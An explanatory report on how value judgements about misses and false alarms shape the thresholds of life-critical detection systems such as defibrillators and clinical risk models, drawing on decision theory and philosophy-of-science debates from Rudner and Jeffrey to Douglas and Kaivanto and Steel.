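# How value judgements enter life-critical systems that act on what they detect

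## From detecting a danger to acting on it

A life-critical system is one that can kill or seriously injure someone by acting wrongly or failing to act. Many such systems estimate whether a danger is present, then act on the estimate or advise a person how to act. An aircraft's collision-avoidance unit tells the pilot to climb, a car brakes for an object in the road, a defibrillator recommends a shock, and a hospital program flags a patient for treatment. This report calls the estimate the detection. It is usually a probability (a 7% chance of cancer) or a classification (a pedestrian). The decision rule is the part of the system that turns the detection into an action, a recommendation or a decision to wait.

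Evidence can show whether a detection is right, but not which decision rule to use, because detections are uncertain and any rule for acting on them will sometimes do harm. Somebody has to judge how bad it is to act without need, how bad it is to hold back when the danger is real, and who may bear the harm in each case. These are value judgements (philosophers also call them normative judgements), which concern what is better, worse, permissible or required rather than what is the case. The acceptable harm of a decision rule is the kind, amount and distribution of harm tolerated in exchange for something else, such as fewer needless operations.

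### One device from sensor to shock

A first responder or bystander connects an automated external defibrillator to someone who has collapsed, and the device has to tell apart heart rhythms that need different treatment. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart muscle quivers without pumping, and an electric shock can restore a working rhythm. In asystole, the heart shows almost no electrical activity, a shock does not help, and the patient needs chest compressions.

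Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, followed one model of defibrillator through 285 cardiac arrests that the Paris Fire Brigade attended. Some of the researchers work for its manufacturer, Schiller Médical. The sensor is a set of chest pads that record the heart's electrical signal 500 times a second. Compressions corrupt this signal, so the rescuer pauses them while an algorithm examines five seconds of it and produces the estimate, which classifies the rhythm as shockable or not. The decision rule converts "shockable" into advice to shock and "not shockable" into advice to continue compressions. The action is the shock or the compressions.

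After the device recommends a first shock, it follows a more elaborate rule. Fibrillation returns in more than half of patients after a successful first shock, often within a minute, but under the conventional rule the next check comes only after two minutes of compressions. This device starts checking after one minute, with a 16-second analysis that runs during compressions. If the result is "shockable", the rescuer stops compressions and the device analyses a clean signal for five seconds. It recommends a shock only if the second result is also "shockable". Otherwise compressions continue.

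A false alarm is acting when there was no danger, and a miss is failing to act when there was. *Reliability of old and new ventricular fibrillation detection algorithms* describes the worst false alarm for a defibrillator as a shock to a collapsed patient who is not in cardiac arrest. Three emergency physicians labelled the rhythms in the Paris recordings. Of the 2,412 final verdicts that Didon and colleagues scored, 692 concerned real fibrillation, and the device failed to advise a shock in 35 of them. In the other 1,720, it wrongly advised a shock 10 times. The base rate, the share of cases in which the danger is real, was about 29% here. This is very high for a detector, because the study admitted only patients who had a shockable rhythm at the start.

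The standard for such devices tolerates some errors more than others. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* lists the American Heart Association's goals: a device should detect more than 90% of coarse ventricular fibrillation and more than 75% of rapid ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast rhythm), and should withhold the shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms and more than 95% of other non-shockable ones. A device can therefore meet the goals while missing nearly one coarse fibrillation in ten, but not while shocking two normal rhythms in a hundred. These goals reflect a judgement that shocking a normal rhythm is the error to keep rarest. They don't establish exactly how many missed dangerous rhythms are as bad as one unnecessary shock, because they are only minimums and the number of each kind of error also depends on how often each rhythm occurs.

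### Deriving the threshold

Most detectors produce a graded score or probability, and the system acts when that number is above a threshold. A short calculation gives the right threshold.

Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real. Let $C_{FA}$ be the cost of a false alarm: how much worse it is to act than to hold back when there is no danger. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a miss: how much worse it is to hold back than to act when there is one. Each cost is thus a difference from the right action in that case, and "cost" covers any harm, with or without a price. If the system acts, there is a chance of $1-p$ that it did so for nothing, so the expected cost of acting is $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$. If it holds back, the expected cost is $p\,C_M$. Acting is better when

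$$(1-p)\,C_{FA} < p\,C_M .$$

Adding $p\,C_{FA}$ to both sides and dividing by the sum of the costs gives

$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_M} .$$

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm, so doubling both changes nothing. If a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, and the system should act even though it will be wrong in nearly all the cases just above that threshold. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, derive the same formula and conclude that a probability alone justifies no action when nobody has stated how bad each error is.

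The formula can also be used in reverse. A threshold of $t$ implies that a miss is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, and refuse it below that. His threshold implies that he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, whether or not he has ever thought of it that way.

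The harm of an error should be measured against the outcome of the right action, as a cancer example from Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, shows. Their model estimates the risk that a woman has ovarian cancer. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for women whose cancer goes undetected, 5 for women who have surgery for a benign tumour, 0 for women correctly left alone, and 15 for women whose cancer is found, because early treatment does not save everyone. The harm of a miss is then 95 − 15 = 80 and the harm of a false alarm is 5 − 0 = 5, so the risk threshold for surgery is 5/(5 + 80), about 6%. Using 95 as the harm of a miss would include harm that would have happened even if the cancer had been found. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns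 that people easily measure such figures from different baselines, and recommends using the situation before the decision as the baseline for all of them.

A table of this kind is a small cost function. A cost function gives an optimiser (a program that searches for the best rule) a number for how bad each outcome or action is compared with the others. The cost functions in aircraft collision avoidance, which must also score sequences of actions over time, are discussed with the design records below.

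A threshold set without weighing missed dangers against false alarms still implies a weighting of them. Standard learning algorithms maximise the number of correct answers, which, as Elkan points out, amounts to using a threshold of 50% and so treating both kinds of error as equally bad. For the ovarian cancer model, the threshold that minimises the total number of errors in the data is 31%. At that threshold the model catches 88% of cancers and wrongly flags 15% of the women without cancer. At 6% it catches 98% and wrongly flags 39%. Choosing 31% treats a needless operation as being as bad as an undetected cancer, even if the person choosing it took the number from a statistics package and would not call the choice a moral one.

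The formula assumes that $p$ is accurate, but a change in the base rate can make it inaccurate. Suppose developers train a detector on equal numbers of ill and well patients, and a hospital then uses it where 2% are ill. If nothing else about the patients differs, Bayes' rule corrects the detector's output by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, a correction that Elkan works out in general form. An output of 50% then means a true probability of 2%. A hospital that makes no correction and leaves the threshold at 50% therefore acts at a true risk of 2%. This treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, which might be sensible, although nobody chose that ratio.

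### A choice between two settings

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 patients are ill, and a hospital can run its detector at either of two settings. Setting A catches 90% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of the well ones, while Setting B catches 70% and wrongly flags 5%. The last row shows a detector that never flags anyone.

| Setting | Ill patients caught | Misses | False alarms | Correct overall |
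|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 20 | 1,960 | 80.2% |
| B | 140 | 60 | 490 | 94.5% |
| No flags | 0 | 200 | 0 | 98.0% |

A hospital that chooses A over B accepts 1,470 more false alarms to avoid 40 misses. It therefore treats a miss as at least 1,470/40 = 36.75 times as bad as a false alarm. If it considered a miss only 20 times as bad, B would do less harm by that weighting.

If A and B are two thresholds on the same score, A flags everyone B flags plus another 1,510 people, of whom 40 are ill. That is 2.65%, which is also what the formula gives for a cost ratio of 36.75. So in choosing between A and B, the hospital is deciding whether to treat these additional people, about one in 38 of whom needs treatment.

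The figure of 36.75 is a lower bound. To get an upper bound, an observer needs a more cautious setting that the hospital rejected. Suppose a setting C would catch 95% of the ill and wrongly flag 40% of the well, giving 10 misses and 3,920 false alarms. C would have 10 fewer misses than A but 1,960 more false alarms. By choosing A over C, the hospital treats a miss as at most 196 times as bad as a false alarm, so its ratio lies between 36.75 and 196.

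The table can't show whether that range is right. A ratio of 37 looks too low if the illness kills quickly and a false alarm means a second blood test, but much too high if the illness is mild and a false alarm means surgery. The accuracy figures are the same in both cases. Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide, since the detector that never flags anyone scores higher on it than both of the others. More data would make the estimates of the error rates more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the range is right.

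### Inferring a cost ratio from behaviour

Even if the hospital in the example never stated a ratio, an observer who knows which settings were available and which one it chose can compute the range. The same reasoning works on single decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study it under the name inverse decision theory in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They scale the costs of a false alarm and a missed case so that they add up to one, which makes the threshold equal to the cost of a false alarm. An observer who watches an emergency doctor treat some possible heart attacks and not others can look for the probability at which the doctor starts treating. That probability gives the doctor's ratio.

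An observer can learn how an official weighs liberty against infection only from uncertain cases. Any official would release a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, but reasonable officials could differ over a traveller with some symptoms and no test result. Laidlaw and Russell prove that with no uncertainty an observer cannot identify the ratio at all, and that the number of decisions needed falls as more cases lie near the threshold. Their basic result assumes that the decision maker handles the evidence perfectly and that the observer knows how the evidence relates to the truth. They relax the first assumption to cover people who, for instance, ignore part of the patient's record, and show that under further conditions the observer can still recover the ratio exactly.

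An observer can ask a language model for the probability directly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model how likely a diagnosis is and, in a separate query, what it would decide. They then infer the weights on different errors that best explain its decisions. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) apply the method to emergency triage in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, where the choice is whether to send a patient to the emergency department. A system that refers patients whenever it estimates the chance of an emergency at more than about one in eleven behaves as though a missed emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

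This inference shows only that a system behaves as though it weighed the two costs in a certain ratio. It doesn't reveal the absolute size of either cost, and it assumes that the decisions follow a single consistent rule. If the probabilities are wrong, it also confuses those errors with value judgements. Suppose a system acts once its own estimate reaches 10%, but only 5% of the patients with that reading turn out to be ill. The ratio is 9 based on the system's estimates and 19 based on what happens to patients. The first number is the better guide to what the makers intended, if they trusted the estimates, but patients have more reason to care about the second.

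An inferred ratio also need not be anyone's considered opinion. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, discusses a laboratory technician who runs standard tests without knowing what trade-offs went into them, and an engineer on a deadline who ships whatever works. Inductive risk, discussed in the next section, is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, with the consequences of each. The trade-off inside an instrument may reflect the values of an institution, of people who set a convention decades ago, or of no one. Magnus borrows the term "value inertia" for old trade-offs that persist because the practice containing them persists.

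### Entry points other than the threshold

A debate about the right threshold can overlook value judgements made earlier or elsewhere in the system. The least conspicuous are in the labels. Someone must decide which cases were dangers before anyone can count misses, and a different decision can greatly change that count even if the system's threshold and estimates stay the same. In the defibrillator study, fibrillation counts towards the performance goal if the trace swings by more than 200 microvolts. Between 100 and 200, it goes into an intermediate class to which the goals don't apply. The triage study shows how much the number of emergencies can depend on such decisions. Its main analysis has 576 case descriptions, of which 64 are emergencies, and leaves out 384 in which physicians agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure about the emergency department. In a second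 analysis, Yamin and colleagues count such borderline cases as emergencies and add some textbook ones, giving 640 emergencies out of 1,248 cases.

The threshold also depends on which outcomes are counted. The ovarian cancer figures are based on death and severe illness, and they set the harm of the ultrasound scan at zero because the scan is safe. They leave out money and time off work, which Wynants and colleagues say a health economist might include. If including more outcomes doubled the harm assigned to an unneeded operation from 5 to 10 and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise from 6% to 11%, and some women who now have surgery would not.

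A threshold can also depend on whose harm is counted. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists are long, a false alarm harms other patients by delaying treatment they need. A cost function that covers only the patient being treated leaves out this harm. They also report that physicians tend to value health outcomes differently from patients, and hold that the patients' valuations matter more. The threshold can therefore change depending on who was asked to value the outcomes.

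Waiting has its own drawbacks. A doctor can often order another test before deciding whether to treat, so *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, tests first between the two, and treats at once above the upper one. Both thresholds depend on the risks of the test as well as on the treatment. Where evidence arrives continuously, the designer has to assign a penalty to each further observation and weigh it against the penalty for a wrong decision. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) formulates the problem this way.

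The defibrillator's early check helps some patients and puts others at risk. A patient whose fibrillation has returned gets a shock up to a minute sooner, but a patient whom no shock can help may go without compressions during a mistaken check. Didon and colleagues found at least one such needless interruption in 76 of the 271 patients whom the device monitored during compressions, with a median of ten seconds without compressions each time. They describe a competitor's device as intended to give non-shockable patients two unbroken minutes of compressions, so the two manufacturers started from the needs of different patients.

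Finally, a system needs a default for when the evidence is unclear or an instruction is missing. If the defibrillator's two analyses disagree, the default is compressions, so a patient whose fibrillation the device misses still gets some circulation and another check soon after. If the default were to do nothing, the same error rate would lead to more deaths. Defaults also take the place of priorities that nobody stated. The triage study found that, without stated priorities, language models varied widely in how much weight they gave to missed emergencies, and that the weight changed even with the amount of reasoning the same model did. The study concludes that default behaviour "is not neutral", and recommends that a system without stated priorities either ask for them or fall back on a published default that favours safety.

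### Transparent and revisable value judgements

In this report, a value judgement is transparent if affected people or their representatives can find it, understand it and check it against the system's behaviour. It is revisable if someone with the authority to change it can do so, and the system's behaviour changes as a result. For example, a threshold printed in a manual and burned into a chip is transparent but not revisable, while a setting that a technician can change in an undocumented menu is revisable but not transparent, because affected people have no way to find it.

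The definition needs the check against behaviour because a stated value can misdescribe the system. When Yamin and colleagues asked language models for the costs they would apply to a diagnosis, every model had trouble giving an account that matched its decisions, so publishing such an account would tell patients very little.

Hospitals already work with both fixed and adjustable thresholds. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial products that detect abnormalities on X-rays, using the manufacturers' default thresholds. The researchers could not tune both products to their own hospital because at least one lacked probability scores or an adjustable threshold. The hospital therefore accepted whatever ratio of misses to false alarms the vendor had intended. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme called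 PREDICT, in which developers show the clinical team a table with the number of alerts, the share of alerts that are correct and the share of real cases caught at several thresholds. The team then picks a threshold. A team that chooses a threshold that gives three alerts for each real case caught accepts, on average, two false alarms for each patient it finds. This arrangement makes the judgement revisable and visible to clinicians, but it is transparent only if patients, or somebody who speaks for them, can find it too.

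More than one body may also have the authority to revise a threshold. Wynants and colleagues note that in 2013 two American heart associations lowered the risk at which they advised preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and that a federal task force later raised it. A doctor could therefore find support for either treating or not treating the same patient at the same estimated risk.

The sections below cover the evidence about such judgements one kind at a time: philosophical argument, design records, simulations, experiments, crash investigations, audits, measurements of language models, and surveys and consultations. Different questions need different kinds of evidence. For example, a design record can show which numbers engineers wrote down for a near miss between two aircraft, but it takes a survey to find out what passengers would have chosen.

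## Arguments over whether value judgements can be left out of a decision rule

Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century over whether researchers can settle factual questions without judging what is good or bad. Their examples were drugs, vaccines and statistical tests, but the dispute bears directly on any attempt to build a decision rule from facts alone. Its oldest premise comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from claims about what is the case to claims about what people ought to do without explaining the step.

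### From "is" to "ought"

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) use the philosopher Daniel Singer's modern version of Hume's point. In this version, no valid argument leads from non-normative premises alone to a "relevantly normative" conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The word "relevantly" excludes logical tricks, such as inferring "grass is green or you ought to pay your debts" from "grass is green".

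Suppose the ovarian cancer model described above gives a woman a 10% risk of cancer. Using the same figures for death and severe illness, 6 in 100 such women would die or become severely ill with surgery, and 9.5 without it. Concluding that the surgeon ought to operate requires a further premise, such as that surgeons ought to do whatever leads to the fewest deaths and severe illnesses. Someone could reject this premise without making a factual mistake. A surgeon might hold that a death from a needless operation is three times as bad as a death from the disease, because the surgeon caused it. If the surgeon weighs severe illness in the same way, the risk threshold for operating rises from 6% to about 16%, and the surgeon would not operate on this woman.

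Every decision rule therefore includes a value judgement. A developer can accept this and still hope to confine that judgement to one step, after a purely factual detection step. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether this separation is possible.

### Rudner's argument about accepting hypotheses

The classic argument that it is not possible comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It has three premises and two conclusions:

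1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists, in their role as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. A scientist should demand much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. In statistics, scientists express this demand as a significance level. A researcher who tests at the 5% level will, on average, announce an effect in one of every twenty tests where none exists. Rudner quotes a concession in a textbook of the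 time that the usual levels became common without any rigid theoretical justification.

Rudner thinks it is too weak to argue that values enter science because scientists choose which problems to study, or because they have human likes and dislikes. A defender of value-free science can reply that scientists choose a problem before the scientific work begins, and that good scientists keep their likes and dislikes out of that work. Rudner's own argument is harder to answer this way because it puts the value judgement in a step of the scientific method itself.

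### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concludes that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He argues that their job is to say how probable each hypothesis is on the evidence. Other people can then decide what to do.

Jeffrey's main reason is that the harm from wrongly accepting a hypothesis depends on how people use it. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus, and a physician wants to give it to a child while a veterinarian wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence that the batch is safe could be strong enough for the monkey but too weak for the child, so accepting the hypothesis would mislead the physician and rejecting it would mislead the veterinarian. Using the strictest standard everywhere would give the wrong answer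 in every less demanding case. The laboratory can avoid the conflict by giving both of them the same probability, which each can weigh against the stakes of their own case. Jeffrey also allows the scientist to make a separate decision for each use.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that reporting a probability of 7% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 7%, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replies that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than accepting any others, but he counts Rudner's point among the weightiest difficulties for his own view. He also concedes that there may be no satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and that his picture looks nothing like actual science, where physics books list Maxwell's equations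 as laws without giving their degree of confirmation. He says these difficulties may defeat his positive proposal, but they would not make it tenable to hold that scientists accept hypotheses.

### Jeffrey's reply applied to machines

Jeffrey's division of labour suits a system that outputs only a probability. If the ovarian cancer model reports a 10% risk and makes no recommendation, one patient can choose surgery and another can decline it, without either having to adopt the developers' view of how bad a needless operation is. But Rudner's point about probabilities still applies in practice, because someone has to decide that the model's probabilities are accurate enough to use. A hospital would reasonably demand more accuracy from a model that guides surgery than from one that predicts missed appointments.

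The division fails for a system that has to act or wait. Jeffrey himself explains why, using the example of a skater. Someone betting on whether the ice will hold can stake more or less depending on their confidence, but someone stepping onto the ice can't arrange to fall only part of the way in. A defibrillator likewise either advises a shock or doesn't, and if it waits for more evidence, the patient goes without a shock in the meantime. If it displayed "83% shockable" instead, a bystander would have to decide within seconds, without knowing how to weigh the harm of a wrong shock against the harm of a missed one.

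Graded actions don't remove the need for value judgements either. A car can brake gently when it is 30% sure of a pedestrian and hard when it is 90% sure, but some rule still has to convert the probability into brake pressure. Gentle braking may be too weak if the object is a child and unnecessary if it is a plastic bag. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how to weigh these errors against each other.

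Even so, the vaccine example is a good reason to separate a machine's probability estimate from the rule that turns it into an action. If a product outputs only "abnormal" or "normal", its maker has accepted or rejected the hypothesis once for every user, which is what Jeffrey warns against. A hospital that screens healthy people and one that treats emergencies then get the same trade-off. If the product instead outputs a probability, and a separate, visible setting turns it into an action, each hospital can apply its own ratio of harms. The PREDICT programme described above does roughly this by showing clinicians several thresholds and letting them choose. A defibrillator has to be ready for any bystander, so its maker or a standards body has to take Jeffrey's alternative and decide in advance for one defined use. The separation is still useful there, because a later committee can change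 the ratio without rebuilding the detector.

A system that only reports can still involve value judgements through the form of its reports. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which they have to communicate results. The same applies to a medical display that sorts patients into green, amber and red. The software takes no action, but someone chose the probability at which amber becomes red, and busy staff will treat the colours as instructions.

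### Judgements made before there is an estimate

Jeffrey's proposal needs a probability that is free of value judgements. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists often can't supply one, because they risk error long before they accept or reject a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel had called this risk "inductive risk" and discussed it only for accepting hypotheses. Douglas extends it to choosing methods, classifying evidence and interpreting results.

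Her most detailed example is a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They dosed rats for two years and then examined their organs for tumours. The female rats' livers became central to dioxin regulation in the United States, and pathologists classified the same liver slides three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The tumour counts differed each time. The 1990 review used a new classification system intended to be clearer, but its seven pathologists still disagreed and settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after that review.

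Douglas argues that because a borderline slide doesn't settle whether the tissue is cancerous, the pathologist has to consider which mistake would be worse. Counting every borderline slide as harmless will miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer than it is and exposes the public to more of it. Counting them all as cancer will raise some false alarms, and industry will pay for unnecessary regulation.

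Douglas supports blinding in general, but shows that hiding from the pathologists which rats received which dose could not fully work here. Blinding makes any leaning affect dosed and undosed rats alike, so much of it cancels out in the comparison. However, rats on the two higher doses had visible liver damage, so the pathologists could recognise them through the microscope, and most of the borderline cases were in those groups.

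Interpreting the results raised a similar problem. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats, which might mean that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, or just that the experiment was too small to detect the harm. Each group had only about 50 rats, too few to reveal an increase of one percentage point. A larger experiment would help, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

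Douglas uses these cases to answer Jeffrey. A regulator who receives only the final risk estimate can't weigh the borderline slides, because the estimate doesn't show how the pathologists handled them. That leaves only the scientists to consider the consequences of misjudging those slides.

The argument also applies to detectors that learn from labelled examples, which estimate the probability that a labeller would call a case a danger. If one hospital's labellers count borderline scans as tumours and another's do not, two models can give the same patient different risks, each accurate by its own labels. Setting the threshold separately won't reveal or correct this difference. One of the controlled experiments below addresses whether people also label differently when they know that a label will lead to a judgement.

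In Douglas's account, values never count as evidence for or against a hypothesis. They have only an indirect role, which is to help decide which errors to guard against when the evidence leaves room for error. A pathologist who calls a clearly malignant tumour benign because regulation is expensive breaks this rule, although the same concern about expense may legitimately affect the judgement in a borderline case.

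### Learned systems and the cost of errors

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies this line of thought to machine learning, particularly programs that predict whether an offender will commit another crime. American courts have used such programs in sentencing. Biddle examines *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, an influential case about a proprietary one. He argues that these systems are value-laden much as human decisions are, because designing them requires trade-offs, and that the effects sometimes fall unequally on different groups. These programs are a useful test of Jeffrey's proposal because they can leave the sentence to the judge and still contain value judgements. Their developers have to decide, for instance, whether reoffending means a new arrest or only a new conviction. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, that decision changes who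 receives a high score.

Training can also build penalties for errors into a model directly. A learning algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to minimise the total penalty for its mistakes on the training examples, and someone has to set the penalty for each kind of mistake. Suppose the training data contain 100 patients whom the model can't tell apart, of whom 10 are ill. Classifying them all as healthy produces 10 mistakes, and classifying them all as ill produces 90. With equal penalties, training therefore produces a model that classifies them as healthy. If a missed illness carries 20 times the penalty of a false alarm, the totals become 200 for "healthy" and 90 for "ill", so the trained model classifies them as ill. The data are the same in both cases, so they can't determine the penalties.

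Developers can keep the penalties out of such a model by training it to output probabilities and applying them afterwards. For the 100 patients, the model would output 10%, and each hospital could decide how to act on that number. This method implements Jeffrey's proposal, and it works well when the model is accurate throughout its range. When a model is too simple for that, its developers have to choose where accuracy matters most. Accuracy around 5% matters more to a hospital that treats at 6% than to one that treats at 50%.

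Once developers have fixed the test cases, the labels and a measure of performance, they can count the model's errors without making a value judgement, but they need one to decide whether that number of errors is acceptable for a particular use. Jeffrey's distinction therefore holds at this stage, even though value judgements went into the labels and perhaps into the training.

### Why a cutoff needs a base rate

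A value judgement alone doesn't give a threshold. The formula in the previous section applies to a probability, but many detectors produce only a raw score, such as the concentration of an antibody in the blood, so someone has to set a cutoff for it. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, show that nobody can set this cutoff sensibly without the base rate, which philosophers writing about inductive risk had largely ignored. They assume that values should influence thresholds and work out what that requires.

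Their tool is signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to separate two groups whose scores overlap. Lowering the cutoff a little catches a slightly larger share of the ill people, $\Delta T$, and wrongly flags a slightly larger share of the well ones, $\Delta F$. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, and let $C_M$ and $C_{FA}$ be the costs of a miss and a false alarm, as before. The change prevents harm of $\pi\,\Delta T\,C_M$ and causes harm of $(1-\pi)\,\Delta F\,C_{FA}$. The cutoff is in the best place when the two are equal, that is, when

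$$\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_{FA}}{C_M} .$$

The left-hand side describes the test, and the right-hand side multiplies a fact about the population by a value judgement. The fact can easily have a larger effect than the value judgement.

Kaivanto and Steel illustrate this with tuberculosis. They take a ratio from a 1971 study, in which a missed case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, and apply it in three places to the same rather weak test. The ratio would differ between countries in practice, but holding it constant shows the effect of the base rate alone.

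| Population | Cases per 100,000 | Well people flagged | Ill people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 2% | 14% |
| Romania | 118 | 10% | 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 870 | 78% | 96% |

With the same test and the same value judgement, the best cutoff flags 2% of well people in the United States and 78% in Lusaka. The difference does not mean that Zambian doctors care far more about missed cases.

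The reverse mistake, using the general population's cutoff for a high-risk group, is more dangerous. Tuberculosis can be up to 17 times as common in American prisons as in the general population. At that rate, the formula implies that a prison using the general cutoff treats a missed case as only about 23 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 400 times outside. Kaivanto and Steel say this practice can be interpreted as placing a lower value on the lives of people in the high-risk group, though nobody has to intend that.

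The 1971 study got the figure of 400 by asking physicians about the value of a correct diagnosis, including its value to their self-esteem and reputation with colleagues. Kaivanto and Steel's method can reveal which ratio a cutoff implies, but people still have to argue about whether the physician's reputation belongs in that ratio.

The same method can be applied to the 5% significance level. For a test that separates true from false hypotheses fairly well, Kaivanto and Steel calculate that 5% is the best level only if the odds against a hypothesis, multiplied by the harm from a false positive divided by the harm from a false negative, equal 3.63. Some philosophers have argued for a looser level wherever a missed hazard is much worse than a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel reply that this argument is incomplete without the odds against the hypothesis. Even if a miss is ten times as bad as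 a false alarm, 5% could be right, or even too loose, in a field where nearly all the hypotheses are false.

A designer who has no idea of the base rate could choose the rule whose worst case is least bad, a criterion called minimax. In his 1956 paper, Jeffrey concludes that minimax doesn't avoid value judgements, because the designer has to judge how bad each error would be to tell which case is worst. Minimax amounts to assuming that the base rate is the least favourable one possible, which is sometimes reasonable but often too pessimistic.

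The costs of misses and false alarms still matter when a detector improves. Kaivanto and Steel show that as a test gets better at separating the two groups, a given change in the cost ratio has less effect on the balance between misses and false alarms, but it still has some effect as long as the groups overlap at all.

### Objections from defenders of value-free inference

Many philosophers reject the inference that social values must settle whatever the evidence leaves open. *Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg 2025) examines this inference in the work of the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson. Johnson starts from underdetermination, the fact that any finite set of data fits many conflicting hypotheses. A learning algorithm therefore needs assumptions that the data don't supply, such as a preference for simple patterns, and Johnson argues that these can carry social values. One of her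 examples is a sleeping drug whose trials ignored differences between male and female metabolism. Treating the male body as standard was simpler, but women took doses that were too high.

Sterkenburg answers that some arguments of this kind are too quick. Machine learning textbooks give reasons for preferring one algorithm to another that concern getting the right answer rather than what is good for society. Such reasons may therefore legitimately fill a gap left by the data without appeal to social values. But he finds that putting them into practice inevitably brings in other value judgements, and he explicitly says he is not defending value-free algorithms. He mainly disputes the claim that truth-seeking values can't be separated from social ones, and he returns to inductive risk only briefly.

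He also uses the distinction between motivating and justifying reasons. In an example he borrows, a politician votes for better care for the elderly because he owns nursing homes, but defends the vote by pointing to unequal access to health care. The same distinction applies to a threshold. An engineer may have picked 50% because it was the software's default, which is a motivating reason that has nothing to do with patients. To justify 50%, the engineer would have to explain why a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

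In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) attack the inductive risk argument more directly. They find two claims in it. The first is that science has no non-arbitrary standard of its own for when evidence is sufficient, and the second is that social values may legitimately supply one. They argue that the first claim adds nothing to the familiar fact that all scientific knowledge is fallible, and that fallibility alone doesn't make social values necessary. They also think that critics exaggerate the role of significance levels. A significant result gets a single piece of evidence accepted, but scientists establish that smoking causes cancer by combining many kinds of evidence and ruling out the alternatives.

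Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that values are at least as hard to justify as the thresholds they are meant to set. *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), a later version of their paper, states that setting thresholds by social values leaves this difficulty in place and also lowers the quality of knowledge. More research may bring together two toxicologists who disagree about the evidence, but more rat studies will not resolve a disagreement about how to weigh public health against industry. Uygun Tunç and Tunç recommend controlling scientific error over the long run, across many researchers, and leaving social values out of the assessment of evidence.

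How far these arguments apply to a life-critical system depends on the part of the system. The objections are strong against letting values shape the estimate. If a developer inflates the probability of a heart attack because missing one is terrible, the number is false, and a hospital that then sets its threshold by weighing missed heart attacks against false alarms will count the same concern twice. It is better to estimate the probability honestly and account for the harm of a missed heart attack when setting the threshold.

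These objections don't apply to the threshold for acting. Uygun Tunç and Tunç distinguish scientific decisions about evidence from practical decisions about what to do, and whether a defibrillator should advise a shock is a practical decision. Long-run error control can't settle it, because controlling errors still requires choosing a tolerable rate for each kind. The device also can't suspend judgement until researchers agree, as a scientist may. Other well-known replies to Rudner have the same limit. The philosopher Gregor Betz proposes that scientists avoid value judgements by hedging their claims thoroughly, and Isaac Levi proposes that they accept hypotheses by scientific standards such as simplicity and explanatory scope. But an automatic brake must either engage or not, so hedging isn't possible, and explanatory scope doesn't help determine when it should engage.

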